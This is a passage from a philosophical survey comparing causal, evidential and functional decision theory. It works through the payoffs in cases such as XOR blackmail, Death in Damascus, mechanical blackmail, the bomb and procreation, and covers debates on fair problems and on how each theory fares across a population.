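Neal could answer that an agent with such settled principles can foresee the prediction as easily as the predictor can. She would then already know what is in the box, which his definition of Newcomb's problem excludes. But the theories would still disagree, because CDT recommends taking both boxes, while according to FDT the essays and the prediction would have been different if her function had returned "one box".

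The simulation argument also fails for a twin in another room. Neither twin's choice causes the other's, so a self-interested agent gains $1,000 by defecting, whatever she believes about which twin she is. Neal reaches the same verdict for two embezzlers who face these payoffs and are merely similar. He compares their situation to the impersonal problem, because each is as good a model of any other embezzler of that type as of her partner. By his calculation, EDT tells an embezzler to cooperate unless her knowledge of how such people behave is equivalent to having observed about 1,000 cases, evenly split between cooperation and defection.

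Neal stipulates that the twin embezzlers care nothing for each other. If they are exact copies, this is hard to reconcile with his claim that a simulation would naturally want its counterpart to have the money, since the twins are at least as alike as a simulation and its counterpart. Cooperating costs an embezzler $1,000 and gives her twin $1,000,000, so CDT recommends cooperating if she values her twin's money at more than 0.1% of her own. Otherwise, a follower of CDT defects against an exact copy, while a follower of FDT cooperates.

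## 2017 to 2026: Cases in which the recommended acts agree or differ

Defenders of FDT and CDT have argued about whether the two theories recommend the same acts, mostly by inventing cases. In some cases, followers of both theories do the same thing for different reasons. In others they act differently, and each side finds the other's act absurd.

### Same act, different reasons

In XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites. Termites would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs or lies finds out whether she has them and what she would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) The letter explains all this, and she has just received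 it.

An agent who follows EDT pays, because she can infer from paying that she has no termites and has lost only $1,000, and from refusing that she has them and has lost $1,000,000. The tickle defence does not help here, because she would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly.

Under CDT, paying has no effect on termites. Let t be her probability, after reading the letter, that she has them:

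- pay: −t × $1,000,000 − $1,000
- refuse: −t × $1,000,000

Under FDT, her output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites. Let s be her probability of termites before the letter came. If her function returns "pay", she gets the letter only if the house is sound:

- pay: −s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000
- refuse: −s × $1,000,000

She refuses under both theories. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* also charges her the $1,000 when no letter arrives, which exaggerates the cost of paying but does not change the ranking.)

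Followers of CDT and FDT both keep their $1,000, but they disagree about what would have happened if she had paid. Suppose she has termites. A follower of CDT thinks she would still have received the letter and would have lost $1,001,000, even though the predictor would then have made a mistake, which he never does. A follower of FDT thinks the letter would not have come. Yudkowsky and Soares regard CDT's answer as a sign of what goes wrong with it in other problems.

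Andy Egan's psychopath button is a similar case. An agent could press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like them gone, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she does not want to die. Under CDT, the more she expects to press, the more likely she thinks it is that pressing would kill her, so she ends up almost certain not to press. Under FDT, according to Levinstein and Soares, she can reason that to be a psychopath is to have a decision algorithm that returns such acts. She does not press, because if her algorithm returned "press", she would be a psychopath.

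That verdict depends on the graph. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that psychopathy might instead influence behaviour without going through the agent's reasoning. In that case psychopathy would be like a lesion, and FDT would recommend pressing the button if psychopaths were rare enough.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took their best-known unstable problem from an old story. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death meets the agent in Damascus and tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already perfectly predicted which city she will be in and written in his appointment book that he will look for her there. If they are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. She values survival at $1,000,000.

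Under FDT, the entry in the book depends on her decision function, so she dies wherever she goes. Staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1,000, so she stays. EDT also recommends staying.

An agent who follows CDT holds Death's location fixed. Let x be her probability that she will stay, which is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus:

- stay: (1 − x) × $1,000,000
- flee: x × $1,000,000 − $1,000

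If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she leans towards fleeing. But once she expects to flee, she also expects to find Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce let her keep adjusting her beliefs until the two options are equally good, which happens when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay. Joyce holds that she may then do either. Arntzenius thinks CDT then determines only what she should believe, not what she should do. Yudkowsky and Soares object that if she acts on these odds, about half the time she will spend $1,000 to flee and then die in Aleppo.

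Arif Ahmed added an offer that makes the disagreement sharper. For $1, the agent can buy a truly random coin and let it decide where she goes. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land, so it gives her a 50% chance of survival:

- buy the coin: 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499

Under FDT, this is far better than $0, and she buys it. Under CDT, staying and fleeing are each worth $499,500 when x is 0.5005, and at any other value of x one of them is worth more. The coin is therefore never worth its price, and she declines it. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500 where the sum comes to $499,500.)

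Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets this case wrong. They can point out that Death is already committed to one city and that the coin does not change which one. Gibbard and Harper accepted that whatever the doomed man does, he will have had reason to do the other thing. Causal decision theorists could also appeal again to the well-informed friend. If she had read the appointment book, she would tell the agent to go to the other city, and would never advise buying a coin.

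The friend's advice is a weaker argument here than in Newcomb's problem, where she would recommend the same act whatever is in the box. An investor who does not know which of two companies will fail can sensibly split her savings between them, even though someone who knew would never advise it. The case for declining the coin therefore depends on the agent's probabilities, which give her about an even chance of survival whether she stays or flees, although she is certain that she will die. Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin.

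They therefore add a case that does not depend on how CDT handles instability. Survival is now worth $1,000 and travel to Aleppo is free. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus, which costs $1,001, and if she dies there she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. Her net payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
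| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than either alternative, so no standard version of CDT recommends it. A follower of CDT goes to one of the two cities and gets nothing, while a follower of FDT or EDT climbs and gets $500. The causal decision theorist's only defense is the dominance argument she also uses for taking two boxes, and anyone who rejected it there is unlikely to accept it here. But the example shows that narrow CDT and FDT would still disagree even if philosophers found a better way to deal with wavering.

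### Votes without a predictor

Similar disagreements can arise without a predictor. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can pay $1,000 to reach a voting booth and will receive $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. They claim that ten people who know they all follow CDT will stay at home unless they are already convinced that the others will vote, while ten who follow FDT will vote because they recognise that they reason alike.

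This overstates the difference. Under CDT, voting is worthwhile if the chance that all nine others vote is greater than 0.1%. If the others vote independently and with equal probability, each needs only about a 46% chance of voting. Followers of CDT who start out moderately hopeful will therefore all vote, though they will all stay at home if they start out pessimistic.

A discussion under Schwarz's report produced a harder case for CDT. Three pilots share control of a plane by majority vote, and each must vote to continue or to divert. They have the same data and reason from it in the same way, but there is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case it would be better to divert. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and if they disagree, cosmic rays have probably affected one of them. CDT therefore seems to recommend that each pilot vote to divert,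 so the plane never reaches its destination. EDT recommends voting to continue, and so would FDT if the pilots' votes depended on the same function.

Schwarz, who defends CDT, found this "at first glance, perplexing" and noted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up. For an earlier version with automatic pilots, he suggested that the fault lay in the design of the voting system. That may be right, but someone in a badly designed system still has to decide how to vote.

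### Mechanical blackmail

In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail problem, a secret would cost both the blackmailer and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. The blackmailer has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has just received the demand.

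Under CDT and EDT, she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and she pays. Under FDT, she also counts the possibility that the demand would never have come. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects someone who would refuse to pay up:

- pay: −$1,000
- refuse: −e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better if e is below 0.001, or 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, and FDT recommends it even to someone who is holding the demand and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. At 0.11% it costs $1,100, and FDT recommends paying. (The paper prints this error rate as 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110.)

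Schwarz makes the case more extreme by reducing the demand to $1. He thinks someone who could escape ruin for a dollar would be insane not to pay. A reader objected that FDT does recommend paying a small enough sum to a fallible blackmailer. This is true, but Schwarz needs only one case in which FDT recommends refusing to pay the dollar, and it does so when $1,000,000 is at stake and the error rate is below one in a million.

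Schwarz also points out that other people refuse blackmail. Someone with a strong sense of pride might rather ruin the blackmailer along with herself than give in. In the mechanical case, if defiance is worth more than $999,000 to her, CDT recommends refusing, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. Her refusal would then not be evidence of which theory she follows.

### The bomb

MacAskill's main counterexample, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, also has an agent act on a prediction she can see is wrong. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will certainly burn her slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to see which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note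 saying that she predicted Right and so put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

CDT and EDT tell her to pay the $100. For FDT, let H be the sum she would give to avoid burning:

- Left: −10⁻²⁴ × H
- Right: −$100

FDT recommends Left unless H is more than $10²⁶, even though the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each option would bring her should choose the option with the highest payoff. He thinks every plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle.

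FDT's defenders reply that the principle leaves out how the agent came to face the bomb. An agent whose function returns "Left" almost never finds a bomb there, and MacAskill describes only the one case in a trillion trillion in which she does. One reader compared the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet with excellent odds. On this view, a decision problem should include that history, and one should judge a policy by how well it does across all the cases that could arise.

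The comparison with gambling has a weakness. The gambler complains after he has lost, when he can do nothing about it, but the agent in front of the bomb can still save her life for $100.

MacAskill has a simpler objection to relying on the beliefs one held before seeing the evidence. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. By her old beliefs, avocado is the better choice. The reader answered that her old beliefs also favour a policy of choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. This is correct and shows that refusing to update does not mean ignoring what one learns. But it does not resolve the bomb case, where the best policy by the agent's old beliefs does require burning.

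Another reader noticed that the story does not specify what the simulation saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it. The real agent can then follow a policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. This policy gives the predictor no reason to plant a bomb, and FDT recommends Right if the agent sees one anyway. The counterexample therefore works only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

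In that case, an agent who follows CDT must consider whether she is the simulation. If she expects to take Right, she has about an even chance of being real, so the risk of burning is far too great for her to take Left. If she expects to take Left, the real person will almost never see a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation and can save the real person $100 by taking Left. Both choices are stable, as in the earlier blackmail case with a simulation.

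### Procreation

In Schwarz's other counterexample, someone is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose that a childless life is worth 100 to her, a miserable life 60, and not existing 0. Let p be the probability that her father's choice depended on the same output as hers, and suppose that otherwise he would have had a child anyway. FDT then gives:

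- have a child: 60
- have no child: (1 − p) × 100

She should have a child if p is greater than 0.4. Under CDT and EDT, she already exists whatever she decides, so she compares 60 with 100 and remains childless.

Several readers objected that the father could not have faced the same choice. If he had a child only to secure his own existence, then so did his father, and so on back to an ancestor whose parents did not follow FDT. That ancestor had no such reason and would have remained childless. Schwarz answered that the story requires only that the agent has reason to believe her father's choice was the same. FDT's defenders could also say that father and daughter had different information, so their choices depend on different outputs. FDT has no general method for deciding whether an arrow should connect those outputs.

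Another reader thought the comparison unfair, because followers of CDT choose between a good life and a bad one, while followers of FDT choose between a bad life and none. But that is how FDT describes the options. Two sisters with the same father, one following CDT and the other FDT, would both exist and could both remain childless, but only the one following FDT would end up miserable.

### The verdicts compared

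The table below compares these cases with the earlier ones. Its verdicts apply when predictors are almost perfect and have modelled the agent's reasoning. "CDT over policies" means the agent chooses a policy by its effects before anyone makes a prediction, then keeps to it. In the column for self-locating CDT, predictors use conscious simulations that care about the real person, and termites are unlikely. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on a disputed graph or on a detail missing from the story.

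| | Narrow CDT | CDT over policies | Self-locating CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box | one box | one box |
| Transparent version | both boxes | one box | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | smoke | smoke | refrain | smoke* |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | refuse | refuse | pay | refuse |
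| Death in Damascus | wavers | stay | wavers | stay | stay |
| Random coin | decline | buy | decline | buy | buy |
| Mechanical blackmail | pay | refuse | either | pay | refuse |
| Bomb | Right | Left* | either* | Right | Left* |
| Procreation | no child | no child | no child | no child | child* |

Self-locating uncertainty makes CDT agree with FDT in Newcomb's problem but not in Death in Damascus. Suppose that Death predicts the agent's choice by simulating her, and that travel is free. If she is real, she wants to avoid the city her simulation chose. If she is the simulation, she wants to send Death to the city the real person will avoid. Either way, she prefers the opposite of what she expects her counterpart to choose, so she still wavers between the cities. The coin gives the real person a 50% chance of survival, which is no better than CDT's estimate for choosing a city directly, and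 it costs her a dollar if she is real.

CDT over policies comes closest to FDT, differing only over the twins and Procreation, where the agent's policy has no effect on the other person's choice. But the results in this column depend on when the agent chooses her policy. In the bomb case the predictor is long dead, so if she chooses only now, her policy can't affect the prediction and CDT recommends Right. Keeping to a policy after the prediction also requires an additional rule, which CDT can't supply according to earlier sections.

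### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT more from how much its followers win than from intuitions about such examples. They concede that no theory can do best in every problem, since a mind reader could always pay people for following EDT or punish them for following FDT. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor's response does not depend on how someone reaches the decision to take one box.

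Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Someone could keep a copy of an agent who follows FDT and punish anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the agent always loses and people who follow other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think one should compare her result with that of a CDT follower who is punished for choosing as his own copy does, but they have no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

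Schwarz objects to the word "depends". If it refers to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would happen had the agent acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on box contents that she can't influence. He grants that there may be a reading on which followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, but calls it "a very special and peculiar reading, tailored to FDT".

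The objection is sound, because the same winnings can support either side. Take a million people who would pay in mechanical blackmail and a million who would refuse, with an error rate of 0.09%. All the payers receive demands and lose $1,000 each. Only 900 of the refusers receive demands, but each of them loses $1,000,000:

| | People who would pay | People who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss over everyone | $1,000 | $900 |
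| Average loss among those who receive a demand | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Refusers do better on average over everyone, but payers do far better among people who face the decision. Schwarz thinks comparing agents who face the same decision is the more adequate test, though he concedes he can't prove it.

Abram Demski, whose comments MacAskill quotes, offered a clearer standard by judging a theory on its expected utility under the player's beliefs at the start of the problem. For a single player in a game with known rules, this standard is well defined, and a theory that selects policies without updating is best by definition. But CDT applied to policies meets the same standard whenever the policy can affect the prediction. A causal decision theorist can instead define success by the player's beliefs at the moment of choice, which makes CDT best by definition.

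MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate which act is right with which decision procedure is good to have. He would apply CDT to both questions. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act even if it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because others can tell what sort of person one is. He adds that the best procedure depends on one's surroundings, since no parent would want a child to adopt FDT in a world that burned its followers at the stake.

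### Winnings in a population

If the theories compete, which one spreads depends on the surroundings, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose people meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the twin case. A fraction f follow FDT with the same decision function, and the rest follow CDT and always defect. Those who earn more have more successors.

If followers of FDT can recognise one another, they cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. Their average winnings are f × $1,000,000 + (1 − f) × $1,000, where f is their share of the population, while followers of CDT get $1,000. FDT therefore spreads from any starting share above zero.

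If they can't recognise one another, FDT still tells them to cooperate when f is above 0.1%, because the chance of meeting someone with the same function outweighs the cost. The averages are now:

- FDT: f × $1,000,000
- CDT: f × $1,001,000 + (1 − f) × $1,000 = f × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Followers of CDT earn $1,000 more than followers of FDT at every value of f, so FDT declines until its followers are too rare for cooperation to be worthwhile. Yet at each stage, everyone who shares an FDT follower's decision function would be poorer if they all defected. The two populations differ only in whether people can recognise one another, and this determines which theory spreads.

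Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on both sides claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes to measure a theory by imagining an intervention, such as an education programme, that makes everyone in a population follow it, and asking how well they would do. His models separate the agent's beliefs from the facts, so one can work out what people with given beliefs would do under each theory and what would actually happen to them.

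In the smoking lesion case, this measure favours CDT over EDT, because a population that followed EDT would give up smoking and just as many people would die of cancer.

Sjölander also proposes his own theory, "personal decision theory", in which an agent should choose the act that she believes would give her the highest utility. CDT, as he defines it, uses her beliefs about the average effect of the act in the population. He shows that personal decision theory is best by his measure under certain assumptions.

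In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing does better by such a measure if people learn the theory before the predictor examines them, and two-boxing does better if they learn it only after she has filled the boxes, as with the implant. On the usual graph, where the act does not affect the prediction, personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. It can therefore be best by this measure only if people learn it too late to change the prediction.

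Extending the measure to twins raises a different problem, because making everyone follow a theory changes both players at once. A theory that recommends cooperation then does best, whether the players are twins or strangers who do not think alike. That gives a government good reason to teach people to cooperate, but an agent choosing alone cannot make everyone else follow her theory.
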